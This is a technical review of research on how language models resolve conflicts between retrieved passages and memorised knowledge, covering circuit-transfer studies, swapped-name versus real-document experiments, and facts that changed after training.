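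Researchers can compare head numbers directly only if they run the constructed and natural prompts through the same model. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the order of heads in a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the third head of a layer to do the same job in two separately trained models. Across models, researchers can still ask whether heads with the same function exist and whether they lie at a similar depth.

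### Circuits for different versions of one task

Research on circuits gives some idea of how much the important components vary when only the input changes. A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that reproduces most of a model's behaviour on a task when researchers disable everything else. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested the common assumption that each task has a single circuit. They scored a circuit C by its faithfulness:

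f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the gap between the scores of the correct answer and a particular wrong one, G is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component disabled. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit separates the two answers as well as the full model does, and 0 means it does no better than the disabled model.

Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four simple tasks. Variants of each task differ in syntax, complexity or subject matter but share the same rule linking the prompt to the answer. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts, keeping the top 5% of connections, and tested it on 200 new prompts from the same variant and from others. Of the 136 pairs of variants across three models, there were 43 in which each circuit also worked on the other variant, 86 in which only one circuit did, and seven in which neither did.

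One of the tasks lists which object is in which box and then asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object on the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth, so moving the answer further down the list was enough to make the circuit fail. The answer's position also varies in retrieved passages, where it may come in the opening sentence or several paragraphs later.

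The overlap between two circuits was a poor guide to whether each would transfer to the other's prompts. The median Jaccard index for connections was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for the seven pairs that transferred in neither.

Finding one circuit on pooled data does not show that two tasks use the same pathways. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit from an equal mixture of arithmetic and box questions had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. Yet the circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. The mixed circuit was largely a combination of the two. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. A search on a pool of constructed and natural conflicts could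 likewise return one set of heads that steers both kinds, even if each kind uses a separate pathway within that set.

The main experiment of Bayat Makou and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. They used a copying task in which a sequence of unrelated words ends by repeating its opening, and the model has to supply the word that came next the first time. They varied only how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, 75 in total. In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), the average index was 0.37 for circuits from different bands and 0.39 for circuits from the same band, so most of the variation came from the search procedure and very little from word frequency.

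They then tested whether the differences affected accuracy. Starting from the connections common to all five conditions, they added those specific to one band and measured how much accuracy rose. Accuracy in the other bands rose 81% to 97% as much as in the connections' own band, depending on the model. So connections that looked specialised for rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, the figures were 94% to 99%.

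The transformers with two cues show the same method's results when the routes do differ. Circuits from repeated searches under one cue had an overlap index of 0.79. Circuits for different cues had an index of 0.21, slightly above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. The connections specific to one route gave no benefit on the other, with a transfer of −0.06. Transfer shows the contrast with the frequency bands more clearly than overlap does, because the large Pythia models also had low overlaps.

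A difference between two circuits is not enough to show that a model uses different mechanisms, because the search may have picked one of several interchangeable sets of connections. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts can show whether the mechanisms differ, and the result depends on what changed between the prompts. Changing word frequency left the copying mechanism intact, but changing the position of an answer in a list often stopped a circuit from working. Replacing a template with a news article changes both, along with much else.

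When transfer works in only one direction, the cause may be a difference in circuit size. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common ones, but circuits found on common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the connections in the common-word circuits. Rai and colleagues kept every circuit at 5% of connections, so size can't explain their 86 one-way results. A study of conflict heads should likewise take the same number of heads from each dataset.

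Two kinds of conflict could use the same heads but different connections between them. Experiments that intervene on whole heads might not detect this difference, because intervening on a head changes everything it passes on. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the components in the shared core, instead of only those the search had selected, accuracy in Pythia-1.4B rose by 85 percentage points.

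### What else changes when a conflict is natural

Natural conflicts tend to differ from Poland-type prompts in at least seven ways besides their origin, any of which could stop an intervention from transferring.

| Difference | Typical constructed prompt | Typical natural conflict | How to hold it constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the memory | A familiar fact | Often a rare or recently changed fact | Match how consistently the model gives its answer without a passage |
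| Truth of the passage | False | True, false or disputed | Compare false passages with false ones and true with true |
| Length | One sentence | One or more paragraphs | Match the word count and the position of the answer |
| Fluency | A template or a passage with a swapped name | Ordinary prose | Use prose of similar quality for both |
| Plausibility | Often absurd | Usually believable | Have people rate the claims, then match the ratings |
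| Number of sources | One | Several, some irrelevant | Supply the same number of passages |
| Task | Completing a sentence | Answering a question or checking a claim | Use one instruction and one answer format |

The instruction alone can change whether a model answers from a document or from its own knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes a test of five models on 100 questions, each accompanied by a sentence that gives a false answer. The questions and false sentences stayed the same while the instruction changed. When told to use only the document, the models gave the false answer essentially every time. When they were told to use their own knowledge, the share of false answers fell to 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only to 51% for Llama 4 Maverick and 71% for DeepSeek V3. If an experimenter used one instruction for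 template sentences and another for web pages, the difference between the instructions could easily hide any effect of natural text.

GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence less often when it had already given its own answer in a previous turn (84.0%) than when it saw the sentence straight away (98.4%). Most constructed prompts present the conflicting text straight away, whereas an agent that searches the web after a first attempt has already answered.

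*Three Regimes* also uses the quality of the evidence to explain why two earlier experiments disagreed. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names inside existing passages and found that models kept their memorised answers about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer and found that models followed the text about 96% of the time. Swapping names leaves traces in a passage, which may make the false claim easier to reject. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiments in *Three Regimes* used only short assertive sentences and did not vary coherence. The earlier results could also differ for other reasons, including the choice of models.

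Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Task Matters*. They took questions with more than one documented answer and kept those on which a model backed the same answer across several wordings. They then showed the model a passage that supported its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For a question about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible alternative is that the planet's gravity caused them, and an absurd one is that a dance party did.

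When told to answer from memory, GPT-5.2 gave its memorised answer 89.2% of the time after a supporting passage, 33.7% after a plausible contradiction and 71.8% after an absurd one. Researchers who tested only one kind of contradiction would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the model mostly holds to its memory, depending on which kind they chose. When told to rely on the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on absurd passages than on supporting ones.

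The plausible passages came from existing datasets, but GPT-4o produced the absurd ones by rewriting the supporting passages, so the 38-point gap between them may reflect machine editing as well as plausibility. The drop from 89.2% to 33.7% is easier to interpret, because both sets of passages came from the existing datasets.

Sun and colleagues did control for length in another experiment. Adding an explanation to the plausible contradictions made models rely on the passage more. For comparison, they repeated the original passage until it was about as long as the version with the explanation. Repetition worked at least as well when models were supposed to use the passage, and it distracted them less when they were supposed to answer from memory. Part of an apparent effect of better evidence can therefore come from the same claim taking up more of the prompt.

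When a prompt contains several sources, their order may matter. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* reports that a single wrong worked example lowered accuracy by up to 58 percentage points, even though correct examples far outnumbered it. The size of the loss depended on the wrong example's position in the prompt. Search results also appear in an order, so a comparison with several passages should vary which one comes first.

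### A comparison that changes one difference at a time

Researchers could separate these influences with a series of prompts that leads from the template to the retrieved page in small steps. Take the question of Australia's capital. A model that reliably answers "Canberra" may meet the false answer "Sydney" in an invented sentence, but some people also believe it and write it down. The series might run as follows:

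1. A template sentence states that the capital of Australia is Sydney.
2. The same sentence appears among neutral sentences, which bring the text to the length of a paragraph.
3. A paragraph written for the experiment makes the same claim in fluent prose, at the same point in the text.
4. A paragraph of the same length from a real web page makes the claim.
5. The real paragraph appears together with other search results.

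The question, the memorised answer, the falsity of the claim and the instruction stay the same in every version. Comparing the third and fourth versions comes closest to isolating the effect of natural origin, provided that readers find the two paragraphs equally fluent and convincing. Locating attention heads requires more than one question, so the experiment needs a few hundred such series.

For any two neighbouring versions, the researchers would split the questions into two halves. On one half, they would rank the heads separately for each version and take the same number from the top of each ranking. On the other half, they would apply the same intervention to each set of heads and test its effect on both versions. They would do the same with equally many random heads from the same layers. Repeating the procedure with different splits would show how much the selected heads vary when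 the kind of conflict stays the same.

Suppose, as an invented example, that heads located using the written paragraphs raise the share of memorised answers by 60 percentage points on written paragraphs and by 44 points on web pages. On web pages, heads located using web pages raise it by 50 points, and random heads raise it by 2. The 44 points should be compared with the 50 rather than the 60, because web pages may be harder to steer with any set of heads. Subtracting the effect of random heads from both figures gives a transfer of 42/48, or about 88%, which would be good evidence for a shared or interchangeable pathway.

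If the heads from the written paragraphs had raised the share on web pages by only 5 points, the transfer would be 3/48, or about 6%, and separate pathways would be the more likely explanation. But if the heads located on the web pages had also raised it by only 5 points, the search would have failed to find an effective pathway for web pages, and the poor transfer would be little evidence about whether the two kinds of text share one.

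The researchers would also need to count answers that match neither source. At the strongest setting that Ortu and colleagues allowed in LLaVA-NeXT, the memorised word ranked above the pictured word more often, but its average rank among all possible next words fell from third to 31st. An intervention can therefore make the model favour one word over the other while making it less likely to produce either. Running the same intervention on prompts without a conflict, as Ortu and colleagues did with their questions about objects, would show whether it damages anything else.

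The truth of a passage is harder to hold constant than its length or wording, because widespread mistakes like the one about Sydney are limited in number and many real pages that contradict a model's memory are correct. Researchers can vary truth and origin separately by using facts that changed after the model was trained, since people have written genuine text supporting both the old answer and the new one.

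## Real documents that correct a model's mistakes

Most of the constructed prompts described so far pair a correct memory with a false text. Developers usually add a search system for the opposite case, in which the model is mistaken or out of date and the document is right. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) examined that case in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* and contrasted their results with earlier work on altered passages. They used versions of Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old, so their figures are mainly of historical interest, but later papers still rely on them. *BlindToChange* (2026), a study of whether AI agents notice that facts have changed, cites them as the result for real corrective documents.

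### From wrong answers to conflicts

Kortukov and colleagues took six public datasets in which each question comes with a passage containing the answer. They sorted the questions in three stages:

1. The model answers every question without a passage. A few worked examples in the prompt show it the expected format.
2. The researchers discard the questions that the model answered correctly. They also discard answers that the passage doesn't contradict, such as one that is merely too broad. Two smaller models make these judgements. One decides whether two answers mean the same thing, and the other decides whether the passage implies the model's answer.
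3. The model answers the remaining questions again, this time with the passage.

One question is which disease Nikola Tesla contracted in 1873. Without a passage, the model answers "malaria". According to the passage, Tesla returned to his birthplace, caught cholera and spent nine months in bed. If the model then answers "cholera", it has updated correctly, and if it still answers "malaria", it has kept its old answer. Any other wrong answer counts as an incorrect update.

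This material meets two of the three criteria for a natural conflict, because nobody invented the disagreement or altered the passage. It fails the third because the researchers assumed perfect retrieval and always supplied a single passage containing the answer.

The number of conflicts depended on how many questions each model already answered correctly. Llama2-7B was left with 3,475 of the 4,212 questions about news articles in NewsQA, and Mixtral with only 1,185 of the 7,785 general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA. The table gives the percentage of remaining questions on which each model kept its old answer.

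| Dataset | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Mixtral-8x7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| SQuAD | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| NewsQA | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| TriviaQA | 3.4 | 3.3 | 6.2 | 12.0 |
| SearchQA | 2.2 | 0.7 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| HotpotQA | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The main finding, a range of 0.1% to 6.2%, covers the first three models. GPT-3.5, whose results are in an appendix, went as high as 12.0%.

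Incorrect updates were far more common than kept answers. Llama2-7B gave the correct answer on 77.0% of the questions on average and a new wrong answer on 21.3%. Many of these errors are weak evidence of how well a model reads, though. Kortukov and colleagues labelled 100 of Mixtral's incorrect updates on Natural Questions by hand. They attributed 42 to answer format and judged another 23 to be correct or acceptable answers missing from the dataset.

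### The earlier experiment with swapped names

By contrast, *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) creates conflicts by substitution. For questions whose answer is a person, place, organisation, date or number, a program replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with another of the same type, drawn at random from the dataset's other answers. In one altered passage, about the First World War, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany. In another, the fashion designer Mary Quant replaces Saint Peter as the guard at the gates of heaven. The researchers graded a sample by hand and found the new name grammatical in 84% of the altered passages, compared with 98% for the originals.

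Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage. After the swap, a model trained on Natural Questions still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and a model trained on NewsQA did so up to 75% of the time. Kortukov and colleagues compare these figures with their own and conclude that models update far more readily from real documents.

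However, the two figures are maxima, and they depend heavily on what the models had seen before. The models were versions of T5, an older language model, which the researchers had trained further on the question datasets themselves. To measure reliance on memory, they used a memorisation ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of original answers and p_s the share of substituted ones, so the ratio leaves out all other answers. For a T5 model trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set, 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not occur in that set, and 9.3% on NewsQA. The 75% figure therefore describes a model trained on NewsQA, and the model trained on Natural Questions kept far fewer of its original answers on the same dataset.

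Kortukov and colleagues prompted general-purpose models without training them on these datasets, so the lower ratios may be the fairer comparison. But these ratios are also imperfect, because Longpre and colleagues did not ask their models the questions without a passage, so a model may have had no memorised answer to give instead.

### What else could explain the difference

The two experiments used different models, facts and instructions, and only one used genuine passages. Other studies kept the swapped names but changed some of the other factors.

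*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) applied the same kind of swap to 21,188 Natural Questions items that GPT-3 had answered correctly without a passage. GPT-3 kept its memorised answer in 4.5% of cases, compared with 20% for the T5 model from 2021. Most of the fall from 20% to the 0.4–1.7% in the table can therefore occur even when the passages are altered and the model knows the facts. GPT-3's lower rate may be partly due to its prompt, which contained 16 worked examples whose answers followed a swapped passage. On SQuAD, GPT-3 kept its memorised answer in 7.1% of cases, so the gap from the rate for genuine passages (0.1–0.4%) is wider than on Natural Questions.

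How a model is trained to read also matters. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), a model trained to read several passages at once had a memorisation ratio below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA when the passages contained swapped names, provided the search reliably returned passages containing the answer.

Coherence, discussed in the previous section, is another possible explanation. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested it by giving the same models both swapped passages and fluent ones that ChatGPT had written to support a different answer. The models resisted the swapped passages but mostly accepted the fluent ones. When the prompt contained two fluent passages against the memorised answer and none for it, eight models had memorisation ratios of 1.7% to 15.8% on questions about people, places and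 works. These passages were coherent but artificial, so models can abandon most of their memorised answers without natural text.

The selection of facts could also lower the rate. Kortukov and colleagues kept only questions that the model got wrong, and a wrong answer is often a guess. For example, one question was about the main performer at "this year's halftime show". Nobody could tell which year that means without the passage, so a model that answers "Beyoncé" has no firm belief about that show to give up.

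Kortukov and colleagues did not measure how firmly the models held their wrong answers. They could have asked each question in several wordings and checked whether the rate rose with the consistency of the answers. Other studies suggest that weak memory is at most part of the explanation. GPT-3 gave up correct answers, and Xie and colleagues had removed questions on which a model's answer was unstable. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, four of five recent models followed a single contradicting text in 96.7% to 100% of cases when they were uncertain of the fact, and in 94.0% to 98.7% when they were certain.

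Xie and colleagues also kept questions that a model had answered wrongly, which slightly weakens the claim that earlier work tested only correct memories. In one of their examples, the model names the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal*, and the ChatGPT passage correctly names Otto Preminger. They did not report such cases separately, so their results do not show whether models give up wrong answers more easily than right ones when the style of the passage stays the same.

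The instructions may also have lowered the rate. For each dataset, Kortukov and colleagues tried 30 wordings and chose the one that produced the most correct answers when the model was given the passage. For four of the six datasets, the chosen wording included an instruction to extract information directly from the context. Sun and colleagues found that conflict has little effect when the model only has to extract a sentence from a passage, and a larger effect when it has to draw on knowledge.

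TriviaQA had the highest rates for all four models, and they also answered most of its questions correctly. The wrong answers that remain may be more firmly held. Another possible explanation is that a few questions have faulty official answers. A model that gives the right answer to one of these would be marked wrong, and such questions make up a larger share of the set once the researchers remove those marked correct.

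Such measurement errors are considerable. When Kortukov and colleagues skipped the filtering and required answers to match word for word, the rate rose to between 2.1% and 9.2%. They say they ran this test on Llama2-7B, but the changes they list fit the results for Mistral-7B, whose rate is normally 0.1% to 3.3%. Longpre and colleagues also required an exact match, but this can't explain their high rates, because it would miss a reworded original answer ("the Astros" for "the Houston Astros") and so lower the rate.

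### When the wrong answer is also in the passage

Kortukov and colleagues then looked at the cases where the model kept its old answer. The passage for the halftime question says that Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl 50 show, with guests Beyoncé and Bruno Mars, who had both headlined earlier shows. The model answered "Beyoncé" both without the passage and with it.

When Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer, that answer appeared somewhere in the passage in 32% to 88% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 28% across all conflicts. Llama2-7B was 4.0 to 10.7 percentage points more likely to keep its wrong answer when the passage contained it. The increase was 2.1 to 10.0 points for Mixtral and 2.4 to 21.4 points for GPT-3.5.

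On Natural Questions, the published figures imply that Llama2-7B kept its original answer about 9.4% of the time when the passage contained that answer and about 0.6% of the time when it didn't. Kortukov and colleagues call this effect parametric bias. The relative difference is large, but even when the passage contained the original answer, the model abandoned it about nine times in ten.

The researchers edited the passages in two ways to test whether models kept their wrong answers because those answers appeared in the text. They first masked the wrong answer by replacing its first token with a space. Llama2-7B then kept its old answer less often on all six datasets, by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points. On Natural Questions the rate fell by half, from 1.4% to 0.7%. Mixtral's rate fell most on SearchQA, by 1.8 points, but stayed at 6.2% on TriviaQA, so the wrong answer's presence in the passage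 can't have caused most of those TriviaQA failures.

Masking rarely increased the number of correct answers. In the three main models, accuracy changed by between −1.8 and +0.3 points, so most of the affected cases moved from the old wrong answer to a new one. If the familiar name had been the only obstacle, masking it should have raised accuracy. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that some of these failures come from poor reading.

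The second intervention added the model's earlier wrong answer to the prompt, on a separate line after the passage labelled "Unrelated text". In one example, the question asks which station besides BBC Radio 5 will broadcast a game, and the added line contains only "talkSPORT". The rate at which Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer rose from 1.4% to 12.5% on Natural Questions and from 0.4% to 12.0% on SQuAD, where its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 77.3%. Across the six datasets, the rate rose by 4.4 to 11.6 percentage points in Llama2-7B, 2.7 to 9.9 in Mixtral and 0.4 to 9.5 in GPT-3.5.

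Llama2-70B was less sensitive to the added line than Llama2-7B, with an average rise of 4.8 points compared with 7.9. Training Llama2-7B on each dataset lowered its average rise to 4.3 points, although on TriviaQA the rise grew from 7.6 to 9.7. Worked examples in the prompt did not remove the bias.

The situation is probably common outside these datasets. For questions whose answers change over time, Kortukov and colleagues found the model's own answer, right or wrong, on 23% to 33% of the source web pages.

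### Does memory change how the model reads?

Kortukov and colleagues interpret the bias as a sign that memory interferes with reading. A simpler explanation is possible, because the experiments did not test a different wrong name. Any plausible name added after the passage might mislead the model, whether or not the model had given that name before. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers would need to add a similar name that the model had not given, such as another radio station, and count how often the model chose it. If the model chose talkSPORT 12% of the time and the other station 11%, nearly all of the effect would be ordinary distraction.

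The same problem affects the naturally occurring cases. A model that extracts its answer from a passage can only choose a name that appears there, so if it reads carelessly, it will repeat its earlier answer more often when the passage contains that answer. The question may also lead the model to make the same mistake twice. For example, a question about a halftime show suggests famous solo singers, with or without a passage.

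Xie and colleagues describe a related confirmation bias. When the prompt contained one passage for the memorised answer and one against it, rather than two against it, GPT-4's memorisation ratio rose from 8.9% to 65.4% and ChatGPT's from 3.7% to 43.0%. A model that ignored its memory and picked one of the two mixed passages at random would score 50%, so GPT-4's result suggests some influence of memory, but ChatGPT's does not.

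Even if memory contributes, it doesn't have to change how the model reads the passage. Suppose memory heads add 2 to the score of "Beyoncé" and context heads add 4 to the score of "Coldplay", so "Coldplay" leads by 2. If the passage also mentions Beyoncé and context heads add 3 to her name's score, "Beyoncé" leads by 1. Memory adds the same 2 points in both cases, so the bias can appear even when the two pathways are independent.

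Alternatively, the memorised answer could direct the model's attention to the same name in the passage. The context heads might then add 5 points to "Beyoncé" instead of 3. Silencing the memory heads would help show which account is right. If the pathways are independent, the gap between the names should shift by 2 points whether or not the passage mentions Beyoncé. If memory guides attention, the gap should shift by 4 points when the passage mentions her and by 2 when it doesn't.

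Kortukov and colleagues measured only the models' answers, so their results cannot show whether the heads found with Poland-type prompts are active here. The bias does suggest that copy suppression is not the dominant influence on this material, because copy suppression would make the old answer less likely when the passage contains it, and the answer became more likely instead. Later work does intervene inside the model. For example, *ParamMute* (2025) suppresses multilayer perceptrons thought to be critical for stored knowledge, to make answers more faithful to retrieved text.

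### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have repeated the three stages on current models. The nearest check, *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026), uses constructed material. It takes the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and replaces the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, under rules that keep each text consistent. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5, answered the same questions about the original and invented versions.

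When the text stated the answer and the replacement had changed it, all nine models did worse on the invented version, by 1.9 to 9.3 points, and the drop was statistically significant for six. Yet the models rarely gave the real fact instead, which made up at most 1% of the wrong answers to these questions and 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to questions that required reasoning.

The low rate of kept answers therefore also holds for recent models, at least on passages that are artificial and internally consistent. However, that rate can miss some of memory's influence. Familiarity with the subject affected these models' accuracy, but the errors it caused were rarely the memorised answer. Kortukov and colleagues would count such errors as incorrect updates, which they did not analyse for an effect of memory.

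Accuracy in *MemoReason* fell as the researchers replaced more of the names and numbers, up to about half, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. Tighidet and colleagues attribute the dip to conflict, because a half-altered text makes false statements about people and places the model still recognises. A fully invented text conflicts less with the model's memory.

A direct replication would also have trouble finding enough questions. GPT-3.5 answered so much of TriviaQA correctly that only 766 conflicts remained, and there would be fewer with stronger models. Kortukov and colleagues expected this and recommended more specialised questions, on which models still do poorly without a document.

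## Facts that changed after the model was trained

Events that happen after a model's training data ends will remain a source of conflicts even for stronger models, because training data cannot record an event in advance. The studies of capitals leave this source out. Fouilhé and colleagues, for example, list as a limitation that they assume every question has a stable answer and ignore change over time.

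In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) built a dataset called WikiRecentChanges. They took 2,380 facts dated to 2025, such as an athlete's new team or a politician's new office, from a December 2025 copy of Wikidata, a public database of facts. They added a similar number of facts that they treat as stable, such as birthplaces. Of the eight models they tested, only Phi-4-mini has training data that reaches into 2025.

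Each fact comes with a true passage and a false one. For the baseball player Juan Soto, the changed fact is his team. The true passage reports his move to the New York Mets, and a false one could put him at the Chicago White Sox. The stable fact is his birthplace, Santo Domingo, which a false passage could change to Havana. A model that took into account which facts can change could, on that basis, accept the passage about the Mets and reject the one about Havana.

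The changes are real, but a language model, Qwen-3-14B, wrote every passage. It paraphrased the true passages from Wikipedia articles, and it invented each false answer and a passage to support it. To check whether the styles matched, Wallat and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a language model. Perplexity averaged 20.7 for true passages and 22.9 for false ones, so style is roughly constant across the dataset. However, the dataset meets only the first of the three criteria for a natural conflict.

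Naturally written text is available for this kind of fact. In *HOH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia and collected sentences that editors had updated. In one, the basketball player Russell Westbrook's team changed from the Los Angeles Clippers to the Denver Nuggets. Their dataset has 96,124 questions, each with the current sentence and the outdated one.

### Models accept true and false changes at similar rates

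Wallat and colleagues instructed the models to evaluate the passage critically and not to rely on it just because it was there. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model gave the answer in the passage.

| Model | False claim about a stable fact | True change | False change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 95.1 | 83.0 | 91.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.2 | 77.9 | 84.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 76.4 | 68.0 | 75.2 |
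| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 94.0 | 83.2 | 88.9 |
| OLMO-3-7B | 91.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 87.2 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 51.5 | 44.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.8 | 63.7 | 60.6 |

Qwen-3-8B adopted false answers about stable facts slightly more often than true answers about facts that had changed. GPT-OSS-120B adopted fewer answers overall, but its rates for the two kinds were also nearly equal.

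The figures for stable facts include many cases without a real conflict, because the models often couldn't answer correctly even without a passage. Qwen-3-8B answered 42.8% of these questions correctly without one, and GPT-OSS-120B 57.0%. In Wallat and colleagues' results, some models were much less likely to adopt the false answer when they had answered correctly without the passage, although the researchers conclude that prior knowledge has little or no effect on whether a model accepts a passage. GPT-OSS-120B adopted the false answer in 43.0% of cases when it had answered correctly and in 77.4% when it hadn't. For Qwen-3-8B the figures were 77.6% and 94.4%. More than a quarter of the "stable" facts can also change, because they concern a person's citizenship, political party or religion.

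The comparison between true and false changes is the most relevant to natural conflicts. Both cases use the same question and passages similar in style, and the model's memory is usually out of date in both. The difference is whether the change happened. Six of the eight models adopted the false change more often than the true one.

Most false changes also contradicted Qwen-3-8B's memory. The model adopted 86.2% of them, but its answer matched the one it had given without a passage only 11.4% of the time. Wallat and colleagues nevertheless put the results for false changes in an appendix, on the grounds that memory and passage agree in these cases.

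The similar rates make sense, because a model trained before the change has no record of it. Whether the change is real can affect the answer only through the text of the passage or something the model learned earlier, such as an announcement or what kinds of change are likely. Qwen-3-14B chose plausible false answers, usually from the same league or type of office, so some of them may have looked more likely than what really happened.

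Some changed facts do not create a conflict. Nearly a fifth of the changed facts are awards, and a new award does not make an earlier one untrue. Wallat and colleagues may therefore count a correct answer as wrong when a model names an older award.

Models that had answered wrongly without a passage kept their answer after receiving a true one in 1.3% to 14.1% of cases, depending on the model. In Kortukov and colleagues' main results, the range was 0.1% to 6.2%. The instructions in these prompts could explain the higher rates, since they invited the models to doubt the passage.

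### What models write about change

Six of the eight models are reasoning models, which write out a reasoning trace before they answer. Wallat and colleagues had Qwen-3-14B judge whether each trace used the fact's changeability to accept or reject the passage. Its judgements matched a person's on 94% of a sample of 50 traces.

The traces differed far more than the answers did. Changeability played a role in 0% to 1.3% of traces about stable facts and in about 3% to 36% of traces about changed facts. The share was almost the same whether the change was true or false. In GPT-OSS-120B, it was 20.0% for true changes and 20.1% for false ones.

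Part of this gap may come from dates. Qwen-3-14B received the date of the change when it wrote about changed facts, but had no such date for stable facts. The judge's instructions also count reasoning about the end of the training data as reasoning about changeability. A trace could qualify by including the statement that 2025 is after the model's cutoff, even if it contained no reasoning about whether teams change more often than birthplaces. Dates do affect the traces. When Wallat and colleagues told Qwen-3-8B that the passage dated from 2023, 27.0% of its traces about changed facts used changeability, compared with 11.1% when they gave the date as 2025.

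To find where the reasoning fails, they divided it into three steps and had the judge check for each one in 1,000 traces per condition. The table gives the percentage of traces that contained each step.

| Step | Qwen-3-8B, false claim about a stable fact | Qwen-3-8B, true change | GPT-OSS-120B, false claim about a stable fact | GPT-OSS-120B, true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices that passage and memory conflict | 16.8 | 10.2 | 42.3 | 19.6 |
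| Considers whether the fact can change | 16.9 | 29.4 | 79.0 | 90.9 |
| Uses this to accept or reject the passage | 3.1 | 25.3 | 3.5 | 62.9 |

Wallat and colleagues conclude that the smaller model mostly fails to detect the conflict, while the larger one detects it and estimates well how likely a fact is to change, but doesn't use that estimate. This is plausible for stable facts. The model had answered half of the stable questions in the sample wrongly without a passage, so 42.3% may be close to the share of cases in which it had a firm memory for the passage to contradict.

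The conclusion fits changed facts less well. GPT-OSS-120B noted a conflict in only 19.6% of those traces but used changeability in 62.9%, so the steps did not occur in the assumed order. The 62.9% is about three times the share in the main experiment but close to the 60.6% that the same model reached when the prompt asked it to consider change, so this result may come from that version of the prompt.

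### Adding dates to the prompt

Wallat and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt. One gave the current date and the date the model's training data ended. The other gave the same dates and asked the model to pay special attention to whether the answer would change over time. With the longer addition, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 74.5% of true changes, up from 63.7%, but it also accepted 74.1% of false changes, up from 60.6%. In GPT-OSS-20B, acceptance rose by 20 percentage points for true changes and by 24 points for false ones.

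The longer prompt barely changed how often GPT-OSS-120B accepted false claims about stable facts, which stayed at about 57%. The model thus accepted new information more often about teams and offices but not about birthplaces, as would be expected if changeability influenced its answers. Wallat and colleagues see a disconnect between the written reasoning and the answers, but for GPT-OSS-120B, changeability may have had some influence without helping the model tell true changes from false ones.

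The connection was weaker in other models. Adding only the dates reduced the share of OLMO-3-7B's traces that used changeability from 34.7% to 15.0% for true changes, but its correct answers rose slightly, from 78.5% to 81.8%. In the DeepSeek model, the longer prompt raised the share of such traces from 2.6% to 23.8%, but correct answers fell from 83.2% to 79.5%.

A model might give such similar answers, despite stating different reasons, because it handles changed and stable facts through different pathways that happen to produce similar acceptance rates. Or it might copy the answer from the passage in both cases and write reasoning that has little effect on the answer. The results for OLMO-3-7B and the DeepSeek model favour copying, as do those for Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B, which accept passages at similar rates without writing a reasoning trace first. Researchers could test this by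 deleting or reversing the remarks about change in a trace, letting the model continue from there, and counting how often the answer changes.

Neither result would identify the components involved, and Wallat and colleagues did not measure attention heads or intervene inside the models.

### Changeability in the model's internal vectors

In the earlier paper *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's internal vectors distinguish changeable facts from fixed ones. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from those vectors, on some kinds of fact and tested it on others. Across six models, the probe was right 74% to 89% of the time, compared with 60% to 64% for a classifier given only the words of the sentence templates. The vectors therefore contain the information, but a probe cannot show whether the model uses it when it answers.
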